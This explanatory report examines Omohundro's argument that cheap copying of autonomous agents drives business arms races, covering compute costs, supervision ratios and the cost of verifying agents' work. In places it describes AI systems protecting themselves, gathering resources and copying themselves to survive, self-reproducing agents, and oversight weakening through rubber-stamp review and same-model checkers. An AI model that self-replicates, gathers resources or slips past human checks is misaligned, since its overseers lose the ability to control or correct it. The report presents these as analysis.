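# Cheap Copying of Autonomous Software and Automated Business Arms Races

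## The argument and the terms it uses

An automated business arms race is a contest in which firms keep investing in faster, cheaper or more autonomous software mainly because their rivals do. The phrase goes back to *Autonomous systems are imminent*, a February 2013 blog post by Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto (Omohundro, 2013). His argument, which is six sentences long and includes no figures, is based on the low cost of copying software that runs without people, and has little to do with how clever the software is. His example was an agent that runs a web business by itself. It rents out storage space or computing time, pays its bills in bitcoin, and hires people through Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks) for the jobs it cannot do. He had in mind StorJ, a proposal by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell. Someone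 who has built one such agent for profit can run a second for little more and collect its profit too. Systems that need a lot of human help, he wrote, are "much more expensive to replicate". He therefore expected "automated business arms races", which he thought would in turn speed up the development of autonomous systems.

Omohundro took the post in part from the preprint of a longer paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which came out the following year, 2014, in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. In the paper, he warned that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. He argued that designers will make these systems approximately rational, meaning that they pick whatever action scores best on average against a numerical goal. If the goals are carelessly chosen, he argued, rational systems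 will protect themselves, gather resources and replicate in ways that harm people. His remedy was to build up to powerful systems in stages, with mathematical proof of safety along the way. The lines about copying belong to the opening claim about pressure and help explain why anyone would build dangerous systems.

They were not his main example even there. He wrote more about speed, with high-frequency trading as the leading commercial case, and he thought military pressure was stronger than any commercial pressure. Readers were more interested in the robots. In his introduction to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which reprinted the paper, Müller (2016) summarized it using its example of a chess-playing machine that starts breaking into computers and robbing banks to win more games, and he left out the business argument. Most of the press coverage that Omohundro (2014) collected in *Autonomous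 Systems Paper and Media Interest* was about robot uprisings and Skynet.

Omohundro concluded that very powerful autonomous systems would appear "within the next decade or so", which means by about 2023. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that the AI industry hailed 2025 as "the year of agents". His forecast was therefore perhaps two years too early, a small error for a forecast about AI. This only weakly supports the copying argument, because he also relied on military demand and the growth of computing power, and agents could have arrived on schedule even if no one had cared how cheaply they could be copied.

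### Four claims in one passage

Omohundro ran several claims together, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. Copying an autonomous agent costs little, and far less than copying software that needs people.
2. The owner of a profitable agent will copy it for more profit.
3. Rival owners will do the same.
4. The rivalry will push developers to build software that needs people less and less.

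Only the claim that copying is cheap is about cost. Anyone with the computing and labour bills can check it, and it could be true even if nobody ever made a copy. The other claims are about behaviour that cheap copying alone would not cause.

An owner has reason to make copies only if they earn more than they cost. Even a cheap copy of a shop that nobody visits loses a little money. Omohundro wrote that an agent "may be replicated cheaply for increased profits", which describes what an owner could do. Two sentences later he wrote about what "we can expect". He was making the ordinary assumption that people who can make money will. That seems fair for most businesses, provided the profit is real and nothing, such as a law, a platform's rules or a shortage of computing, prevents the copying.

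He never spelled out the claim about rivals, but an arms race requires competitors who can get hold of a comparable agent. If one firm has the only good agent and keeps it, cheap copying gives that firm the whole market instead. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that a few companies have tended to dominate many types of software because they can replicate their product at low marginal cost, and that AI agents might monopolise labour markets in a similar way.

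The push toward autonomy depends on autonomous software being cheaper to copy than software that needs people. If both kinds were equally cheap to copy, rivals might still flood a market with copies, but copying would give them no reason to get rid of the people. Omohundro left open how large the difference in cost is, which is an empirical question.

Omohundro also had a separate argument that competition leads to autonomy. In his 2014 slides, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, he listed business and investment as arms races, alongside military and cyber conflict. He gave the ways of winning them as acting faster, acting smarter and being confusing, and did not mention copying among them. A trading firm that removes people because they are slow therefore supports his conclusion but not his argument about copies, though it is easy to mistakenly count such a case as evidence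 for both arguments.

### Who makes the copy

In the lines about web businesses, a person copies the agent, but Omohundro also expected agents to copy themselves. In a companion post from the same day, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that a system with almost any goal serves that goal better by surviving, and that one way to survive is to replicate or to set up proxy agents that work for the same goal. If the copies are in different places, losing any one matters less.

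An owner who copies software for profit has no reason to add a copy that loses money, but a system that copies itself for protection might add one as a spare. Low copying costs help in both cases, but we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. For example, a company that runs a thousand copies of its sales agent has shown that copying is profitable, but not that the agent would copy itself if left alone.

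In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe software that earns money, rents new servers with it and starts copies of itself there, each of which can do the same. They call this reproduction, as opposed to scaling. They also think that arrangements that send some of the earnings back to the developer are likely to appear early. This would be a mixed case, in which the software does the copying but a person still has the profit motive. They concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods is still limited. Omohundro's business argument doesn't depend on such agents, because it only requires owners who can tell what is profitable.

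### What counts as an autonomous agent

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Omohundro's slides define autonomous systems as ones that pursue goals in ways their designers did not plan in advance. This definition concerns how predictable a system is more than how much human labor it needs. A system could come up with plans nobody foresaw and still need a person to approve every step. Each copy would then need a supervisor, so copying the system would be no cheaper than adding a supervised junior employee.

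In this report, an *autonomous agent* is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions without a person approving each one. The definition focuses on human approval because the economics of copying depend mainly on how much human supervision each copy needs. Hadfield and Koh similarly describe systems that plan and execute complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. Their example is an instruction that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023, which was to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

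Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by what the user still has to do. Near the top of the scale, the user is an approver, and the agent asks for help only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. An approver may have almost no work if the agent asks for help once a month, or a full day's work if it asks every ten minutes. An agent's level is therefore a poor guide to its labour cost, and it is better to count the hours of human work it needs. A *supervised copy* is a copy that cannot do its job without regular human intervention.

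Those hours can have two different causes. One copy may need a person because it keeps getting stuck, and another because its maker or the law requires a human to approve refunds. Lassiter and Bent report the view that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability, so a developer can make even a very capable agent stop and ask. Better models reduce the hours caused by getting stuck, but required approvals remain until somebody decides to drop them.

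### What counts as a copy

A *copy* is one running instance of an agent, with its own tasks, accounts and costs. The definition includes tasks, accounts and costs because instances are hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and ask whether these are one agent or seventeen. They propose looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, a principle they develop for questions of legal liability. The accounts are a better guide for questions of profit. Seventeen instances that serve one shop from one budget count as one copy of a shop agent, but they would be seventeen copies if each ran a separate shop.

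*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that an agent's competence can be copied without its account or contractual history. For example, a second shop run by a copy of the agent would have the same skill as the original but would start without its customer reviews.

Copying an agent does not determine who gets the money the copy earns. Gurney and Morstatter ran a small simulation in which eight customers posted 64 route-planning tasks for sixteen planning agents and sixteen exact copies of their planners. They ran it under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was an independent supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay. Under the second, the original provider licensed the copied skill and collected the fee. Under the third, each copy was a successor that shared the original's obligations but was paid for the work it did itself. The routes and completion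 times were identical under all three, and only the ownership, duties and payments changed. Gurney and Morstatter designed the simulation to show this, and it provides no evidence about incentives or efficiency. It does isolate Omohundro's assumption that whatever a copy earns goes to the owner of the original.

### The costs

*Build cost*, written F, is what the owner pays once to create the agent, however many copies later run. Omohundro's slides treat robots similarly, listing a one-time cost plus maintenance and power, with "easy replication". But the one-time cost of a robot must be paid again for each additional robot. The slides give $25,000 as the cost of a "Foxbot", the factory robot of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and report that the company had built 30,000 of them, which comes to $750 million.

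*Running cost*, c, is what one copy spends per day to operate. Qu and colleagues break it down into model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. For an unreliable agent, that waste could be a large part of the total.

*Human intervention*, h, is the number of hours of human work that one copy needs per day, paid at an hourly wage w. These hours count no matter who hires the workers. Even Omohundro's model case, a web-business agent, uses some human help, which it buys on Mechanical Turk. He contrasted it with systems that need "extensive" help, and h measures how much help a copy needs.

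The *marginal cost of a copy* is the daily cost of running one more copy, plus the pay for any human hours it needs. It excludes the build cost, because the owner has already spent that money.

### An invented web shop

A hypothetical agent runs a small web shop. It chooses products, writes the listings, sets prices, places advertisements, passes orders to a supplier and answers customers' messages. It comes in two versions, which differ only in how much human help each copy needs.

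| Quantity | Autonomous version | Supervised version |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost, F (once) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Running cost, c (per copy per day) | $10 | $10 |
| Revenue (per copy per day) | $60 | $60 |
| Human intervention, h (hours per copy per day) | 0 | 1 |
| Hourly wage, w | $40 | $40 |

Revenue here means what the shop takes in after paying the supplier for the goods. The hour of human help might be spent dealing with disputed refunds or a blocked marketplace listing.

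The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Two of the simplifications favour Omohundro's argument. The example assumes that both versions cost the same to build, although the last hour of human help may well be the hardest to automate. It also assumes that every copy takes in $60 a day however many others are running, although a thousandth shop selling the same phone cases would find fewer buyers than the first.

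## What one more copy costs

When the owner of the web shop agent opens a second shop, the new copy, like the first, needs access to a language model, which does the reasoning, and written instructions that describe the business and its rules. It also needs tools, which are programs that connect it to the supplier, the advertising platform and the payment service, and a memory, usually a set of notes on what has happened so far. The instructions, tools and notes are all files. The owner usually rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the second copy sends more requests to the same model, and nobody has to train it again.

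A newly hired shop manager has to find out which supplier ships late and which adverts waste money, and takes that knowledge along when leaving. For software, by contrast, *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes "perfect replication", in which an agent's code, knowledge and strategies pass to other copies without loss. The paper adds that owners can start and stop copies instantly as demand changes, and that copies can keep sharing what each one learns. If customers of one shop keep returning a certain phone case, every other shop can drop it the same day, though that information would be of little use to a copy that sells garden tools. The paper argues from the general properties of software and doesn't measure what these abilities are worth to a business.

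Setting up a new copy still takes some work. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino imagine an entrepreneur called Sam, who has to register a domain name, fill in his contact details and type in a code from his phone before he can sell anything, because web services are designed for human customers. Each new shop needs its own accounts, so its owner may have to repeat these steps. If this takes an hour at the example's wage of $40 an hour, it adds 11 cents a day over a year.

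### Copying the files and running them

Duplicating the files costs almost nothing, as with any software. A copy of a spreadsheet program then runs on the buyer's own computer at no further cost to its maker. But whenever a shop agent answers a customer or changes a price, chips in a data center do a fairly large amount of work, which the shop's owner pays for through the running cost, c. Omohundro's claim that autonomous software is cheap to copy is therefore mostly a claim about c.

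If N copies run for one day, and no copy needs human help, the total cost including the build cost is

F + Nc

and the average cost per copy is

F/N + c.

Over D days, the total cost is F + NcD, and the average cost per copy per day is F/(ND) + c. With the web shop's figures, F = $100,000 and c = $10, the costs are as follows.

| Copies, N | Total cost, first day | Average per copy, first day | Average per copy per day, over a year |
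|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,010 | $100,010 | $283.97 |
| 10 | $100,100 | $10,010 | $37.40 |
| 100 | $101,000 | $1,010 | $12.74 |
| 1,000 | $110,000 | $110 | $10.27 |

The thousandth copy costs $10 a day to run, the same as the first. The average cost per copy falls only because more copies share the build cost. Each shop takes in $60 a day, which leaves $50 after running costs. A single shop can therefore be a poor investment, since it would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to pay back the $100,000 build cost. A thousand shops would pay it back in two days, provided each one still found its customers.

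Most of the saving comes from the first ten copies. Over a year, going from one copy to ten cuts the average cost per copy by almost $247 a day, while going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 cuts it by about 25 cents. An owner with 10,000 shops would have hardly any cost advantage over a rival with 1,000. This matters because the arms race can continue only if rivals survive. For anyone running many copies, the average cost depends almost entirely on c.

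### What a day of running costs

Developers charge for models by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, and charge more for output than for input. In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the newsletter thezvi's *AI #188*. A week later, thezvi's *AI #189* listed Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, a twentieth as much. Top models have cost more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times as much as the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6, based on figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

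For a small web shop with a few dozen messages a day, $10 a day looks about right and may be generous. Epoch AI models an ordinary agent request as 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, because an agent has to read its instructions and history before acting. At Gemini 4 Argon's price, such a request costs 6 cents, so $10 buys about 167 of them, or one every nine minutes around the clock. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price, $10 buys about 3,300, or one every 26 seconds. These estimates leave out tools and fees, which would raise the cost, and the discount developers give on text the model has recently processed, which would lower it.

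Heavier work costs far more. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 in tokens a day, nearly as much as the $320 that the person in the web shop example would earn in eight hours. That is a limit, and average use at large companies seems to be lower. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to around a million output tokens per employee per day. At the rates Epoch AI used for Apple, those would cost about $60 per employee per day with Claude Opus 4.7 and $12 with Kimi K2.6.

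AI costs are best compared with human pay task by task. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined whether models were completing longer tasks only at a higher cost relative to human labour. The length of tasks models could complete doubled about every three months, and the pace was roughly the same under every limit the post set on the ratio of AI cost to human cost, because enough recent models met even the strictest one. The post acknowledges that models may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks of any given length, in which case the ratios would understate AI's relative cost.

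A low cost per task is also of little use if the work isn't good enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its summary in *Our latest work*. Running a small web shop is probably easier than working at a research group, but a $10 agent may still do worse work there than a $320 employee.

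### Falling prices and harder tasks

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it had dropped by about 47% a quarter over the previous three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. They found that it fell four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each date, they used the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score. For GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, they set the score at 81.25% and tracked the cost of answering one question (Tom's Hardware, *The price of AI is crashing*).

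Prices fall faster when an ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that across the study's five benchmarks, prices fell by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new, and by 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, the early rate would cut a price about 75-fold and the later rate less than fivefold. If the shop spent its whole $10 on model use and the model it needed was already two years old, the bill a year later would be about $2.10, compared with 77 cents at the average rate.

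Benchmarks can exaggerate the fall in price. Developers may tune models for well-known tests, and answering a science question is different from calming an angry customer. Roodman and Emberson also suggest that developers can charge more for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the fall reflects shrinking profit margins. This matters less to the shop's owner, who pays the full price either way. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a gross margin of 50%, while Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run. On that guess, half of what a shop pays OpenAI for each copy goes toward OpenAI's other costs and its profit. Those other costs are growing, since training the most advanced models has become about 3.5 times as expensive each year since 2020. An owner who rents a model doesn't pay for its training up front but contributes to it through the price of each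 copy.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will remain a burden. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he reasons that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but each use of the model adds a new cost. Harder problems take more computing per use, so if progress comes from letting models think for longer, each copy becomes more expensive to run. Epoch AI accepted this reasoning but disputed the assumption that the cost of a given level of ability stays constant.

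There is good evidence for Ord's side when tasks get longer. An agent normally has to reread its earlier work at every step. If each step adds k tokens, n steps involve processing about kn²/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the rereading. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use are reread text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call center consultancy found that rereading made up 96% of the input to its own coding agents. Developers charge much less for reread text because the chips can keep the earlier results in memory, but that memory is expensive. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips worldwide could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500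 million if it came with 128,000. Each output token therefore takes about 40 times as much chip capacity when the input is 16 times longer.

Stronger models also push costs up. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, finds that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

Ord and Epoch AI mostly describe different buyers. Buyers whose task stays the same can wait for the price to fall, and running a small web shop is a fairly fixed task. Buyers who need the best available model for ever longer projects may see no saving. But the shop's competitors may move to stronger models, and then last year's agent might lose its customers even though it is much cheaper. In such an arms race, the shop's owner could end up paying frontier prices every year.

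### When everyone copies at once

The formula treats c as fixed, which is reasonable for a single owner, since a thousand more shop agents would barely change the world's demand for computing. But if a hundred thousand owners each added a thousand, they would need computing for a hundred million more agents, and there might not be enough chips.

Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on the best models. Working without breaks, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost two billion agents. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because a chip has to hold both the model and the working record of every agent it is serving.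 Delays in building data centers could postpone some of this, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for so many agents.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because agents depend more on memory and the links between chips than most other uses of AI do. The estimate assumes that each agent already has 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 with each request. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives an uncertainty range of 4.2 to 5.1 and adds that in one check on a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted output. It also reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the GB300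 has eight times the agent capacity of Nvidia's older H200, but its successor should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

Demand seems to be growing faster than capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people and companies want was growing about tenfold a year, based on Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. If the two started out level and kept growing at those rates, demand would be about three times capacity after a year. Epoch AI concluded that the price of using large models would probably rise, and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. It called its estimates highly uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are.

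Prices had not yet risen by late summer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. But there are signs of shortage. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' peak-hour usage limits, and OpenAI lowered some of its limits in the autumn. In November, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. So far, developers appear to be rationing computing more through quotas than through prices. For an owner with a thousand copies, a quota may be worse than a price rise. If c doubled to $20, each shop would still clear $40 a day, but an agent that can't get computing time on a busy afternoon earns nothing during that time.

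Each owner pays only for their own copies, but together the owners use up the quota or drive up the price for everyone, a side effect that Omohundro's argument leaves out. Those who copy early get computing on better terms than those who copy late, so owners have a reason to hurry.

### Copying the faults

Copying an agent also copies its flaws. If the shop agent misreads a supplier's price list, the copies in all thousand shops will too. A customer who discovers that a certain form of complaint always gets a refund can use it in every shop. Copies with different instructions still share the underlying model, so they all stop if its developer has an outage.

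Suppose a fault strikes a shop on one day in a hundred and costs it $500. If faults hit the thousand shops independently, about ten shops will suffer on an average day, and more than twenty only rarely. The owner loses around $5,000 of the $50,000 daily profit and can plan for it. If all the copies fail together, the owner loses $500,000, or ten days' profit, on one day in a hundred and nothing on the other days. The average loss is the same in both cases, but an owner with too little cash in reserve would go bankrupt in the second even though the business makes money on average.

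Most real faults will fall somewhere in between. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's daily loss, a measure of how much it swings from day to day, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two copies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average loss across N copies is then

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

When ρ is 0, this shrinks toward zero as the owner adds copies, which is why insurers like to have many small customers. When ρ is 1, it doesn't shrink. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit, because a thousand copies then spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

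Identical agents are also easier to correct. A thousand human managers would make fewer mistakes in unison, but correcting them would take a thousand conversations, while the owner of the agents can repair one set of instructions and send it to every shop. Somebody has to notice the fault first, so a careful owner might run ten shops for a hundred days before opening the other 990. If a fault strikes all copies on one day in a hundred, the trial would have a 63% chance of revealing it. But the owner would give up almost $5 million in profit from the closed shops to avoid a fault that costs $5,000 a day on average. At these invented figures the wait isn't worth it, and an owner with rivals would be even less willing to wait. Testing an agent this way becomes more expensive as copies become more profitable, because the owner gives up more profit during the trial.

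Shared mistakes can also distort a whole market. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes buy the wrong thing. Market prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. But the mistakes of a million copies of one shopping agent might not be independent. If they all slightly favour the same marketplace, its sellers will do better than the quality of their goods warrants, and prices will no longer be a good guide to what buyers prefer.

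A fault that made an agent multiply faster would be harder to contain. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to produce more than one replacement each. If buyers cannot reliably distinguish mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, until the economy consists of machines making machines and people consume nothing. The result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, whereas the owner of the web shops can look at each copy's accounts and switch off the ones that spend money without selling anything. With a thousand copies, though, a person or a program has to check all those accounts.

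## Why human intervention makes copying expensive

If a person has to check a shop's accounts, or do any other regular work for it, the owner pays for that person's time again with every copy. The daily cost of one more copy is then

c + hw,

the running cost plus the pay for human help. On the first day, N copies cost F + N(c + hw), including the build cost. The hour of help raises the daily cost of a web shop from $10 to $50.

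| | Autonomous shop | Supervised shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy per day | $10 | $50 |
| Profit per copy per day | $50 | $10 |
| Days to recover the build cost with 1 copy | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Days to recover it with 100 copies | 20 | 100 |
| Days to recover it with 1,000 copies | 2 | 10 |
| Human help for 1,000 copies | none | 1,000 hours a day |

A thousand hours of work a day takes 125 people on eight-hour shifts. If the shops open every day and the staff work five days a week, the owner needs 175 employees. The owner also has to recruit them, train them and replace those who leave, which the formula leaves out.

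Omohundro claims that systems needing human intervention are much more expensive to replicate, and in this example they are five times as expensive. The supervised shop is still worth copying, since a thousand of them recover the build cost in ten days. Copying stops being worthwhile only when the cost of human help uses up the whole margin, which happens here at 75 minutes of help a day. At 90 minutes, each shop loses $10 a day, so opening more shops increases the total loss.

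If cheaper computing cut c from $10 to $1, a supervised copy would cost 41 times as much as an autonomous one instead of five times. But owners care about profit, and the autonomous shop would clear $59 a day to the supervised shop's $19, about three times as much instead of five. The $40 difference in profit stays the same until h or w falls. An owner with a single supervised shop would have trouble finding an employee for one hour a day, but marketplaces like Mechanical Turk let the owner buy help a few minutes at a time.

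### How many copies one person can look after

Researchers who study people supervising several robots call the number one person can manage *fan-out*. A common estimate is

fan-out = (time a robot can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

If a shop agent can run alone for 70 minutes and then needs ten minutes of help, its supervisor can help seven other shops for ten minutes each before the first needs attention again. One person can therefore supervise eight shops, a fan-out of 70/10 + 1 = 8. Over an eight-hour day, each shop needs six interventions, or one hour of help, the same as the supervised shop in the example, so 1,000 shops again need 125 people.

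Real supervisors manage fewer shops because each time they switch to a new one, they have to work out what its agent was doing and why it stopped. If that takes five minutes, an intervention lasts 15 minutes instead of ten, the fan-out drops to about 5.7 shops per person, and 1,000 shops need about 176 people.

The shops also don't need help one at a time. If running times and repair times vary randomly around the same averages, the standard queueing model for one repairer and eight machines gives an average wait of 17 minutes for help. On average, fewer than six of the eight shops are running, instead of seven, but the supervisor is still idle for 18% of the day because the requests bunch together. If 100 supervisors shared 800 shops, the waits would be much shorter, as long as the shops didn't all get stuck at once.

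Attention is harder to put into a formula. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites work by Athey and colleagues showing that people have less reason to inform themselves about a decision when an AI usually makes it. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it spends only seconds on each intervention, so the measured fan-out rises even though the shops may be doing worse.

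### Robotaxis

Few businesses publish how many agents each employee looks after, but some robotaxi companies do. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that as of February 17, 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants answer questions that the driving software sends in uncertain situations, but they do not watch or drive the cars. The software can use or reject their advice.

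Keeping seventy people on duty at all times takes 1,680 hours of work a day, or about 34 minutes per vehicle. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so this is less than two minutes per ride. That is much less labor than a taxi needs, since its driver is there for the whole ride. Even so, 34 minutes a day is more than half of what the supervised web shop needs, although staff spend some of that time waiting for questions.

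The Chinese company Pony.ai told investors in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that it was on track for one assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Each of its newest cars in Guangzhou was bringing in 299 yuan a day after discounts and refunds. If every car needed its own assistant, that revenue would have to cover a person's pay for all the hours the car was working, instead of the thirtieth it covers at the target ratio.

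These are staffing ratios, which differ somewhat from fan-out. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include any that are parked or charging, so each assistant probably serves fewer than 43 cars on the road. Calculating fan-out also requires knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that the senator asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Waymo replied that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, but it gave no figures.

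The ratio also leaves out most of the people who support the fleet. Waymo told Markey that remote assistants are a relatively small part of this staff, which also includes mechanics, electricians, security guards and specialists who prepare cars for passengers. The ratio counts the response team members who can arrange a tow, but not the people who drive the tow trucks. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put the fleet at more than 3,800 vehicles and the staff of each depot at about 70. It described a contractor paid $29 an hour to park and recharge the cars, collect their data and pass the dirty ones on to a cleaner.

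Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at one time. Jalopnik mistook them for the company's entire remote staff, but filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 people working 40-hour weeks. All of this work belongs in h if the fleet cannot run without it. Robotaxis are a pessimistic comparison for software that never leaves a data center, though, because an agent that sells phone cases doesn't need people to clean vehicles.

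Many copies can need human help at the same time, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The outage hit nearly a third of the city and turned off traffic lights across it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, treating them as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service in the area. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking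 others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

Requests for help, like faults, can be correlated across copies. A pool of assistants works well when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, but after a blackout they all need the same help at once. Waymo could keep enough staff for the worst day, but it would be paying most of them to wait on ordinary days. Instead it sent the cars more information about outages so that they would act more decisively. In this case, having more copies led the company to cut back a human check. Waymo explained that it had set up the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and was now "refining them to match our current scale".

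Aurora says that a truck will pull off the road by itself if its request for help goes unanswered. This protects other drivers, but the truck isn't delivering anything while it waits. Human help can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

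### Checking the work

A copy stops if it needs help and nobody provides it, but it keeps running even if nobody does the checking it needs. An owner can therefore open a thousand autonomous shops with h at zero and not know whether they are doing good work.

Suppose it takes six minutes to read what one shop did in a day. A person working eight hours can check 80 shops, which is 8% of a thousand or 0.8% of ten thousand. Catalini and colleagues expect people's limited capacity to check work to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. A manager who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short code, which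 people can check in seconds.

In their model, the economy's capacity for measurable work is

T + sA,

where T is the time people spend on such work, A is the amount of work agents could do, and s is the share of it that people can verify. If the hours available for checking are fixed, doubling A halves s, and the agents' useful contribution stays the same. Eighty checked shops would count as 80 shops, however many the owner opened.

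This does not describe the owner's income well. An unchecked shop still sells phone cases and takes in $60 a day, at least until something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and their main worry is that deploying unverified agents will be profitable for each firm while the hidden damage falls on others. So the cost of checking limits how much good the copies do more than how many copies people make. That cost becomes part of hw only when an owner chooses to check, or when a customer, insurer or regulator insists on checking.

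Checking also scales better than in the model when the owner only wants to know how the shops are doing on average. If one shop in ten has a problem, a random sample of 80 will usually estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points, whether there are a thousand shops or a hundred thousand. Since identical copies often share their faults, checking a few can reveal a problem in all of them. But if the law holds the owner responsible for every sale, the owner also needs to find the one shop that has started selling counterfeit chargers, and sampling will probably miss it.

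Using another AI as the checker would be cheap. If the shop agent gets 5% of orders wrong, a checker that independently catches nine out of ten mistakes would leave 0.5% wrong. But if the checker runs on the same model, it may misread the same price list in the same way and approve most of the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence. They also expect human checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and companies are automating the junior jobs where they learn. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If they are right, w will rise for the kind of help that is hardest to replace. However, their paper is mainly a theoretical model and doesn't measure how fast verification costs are changing.

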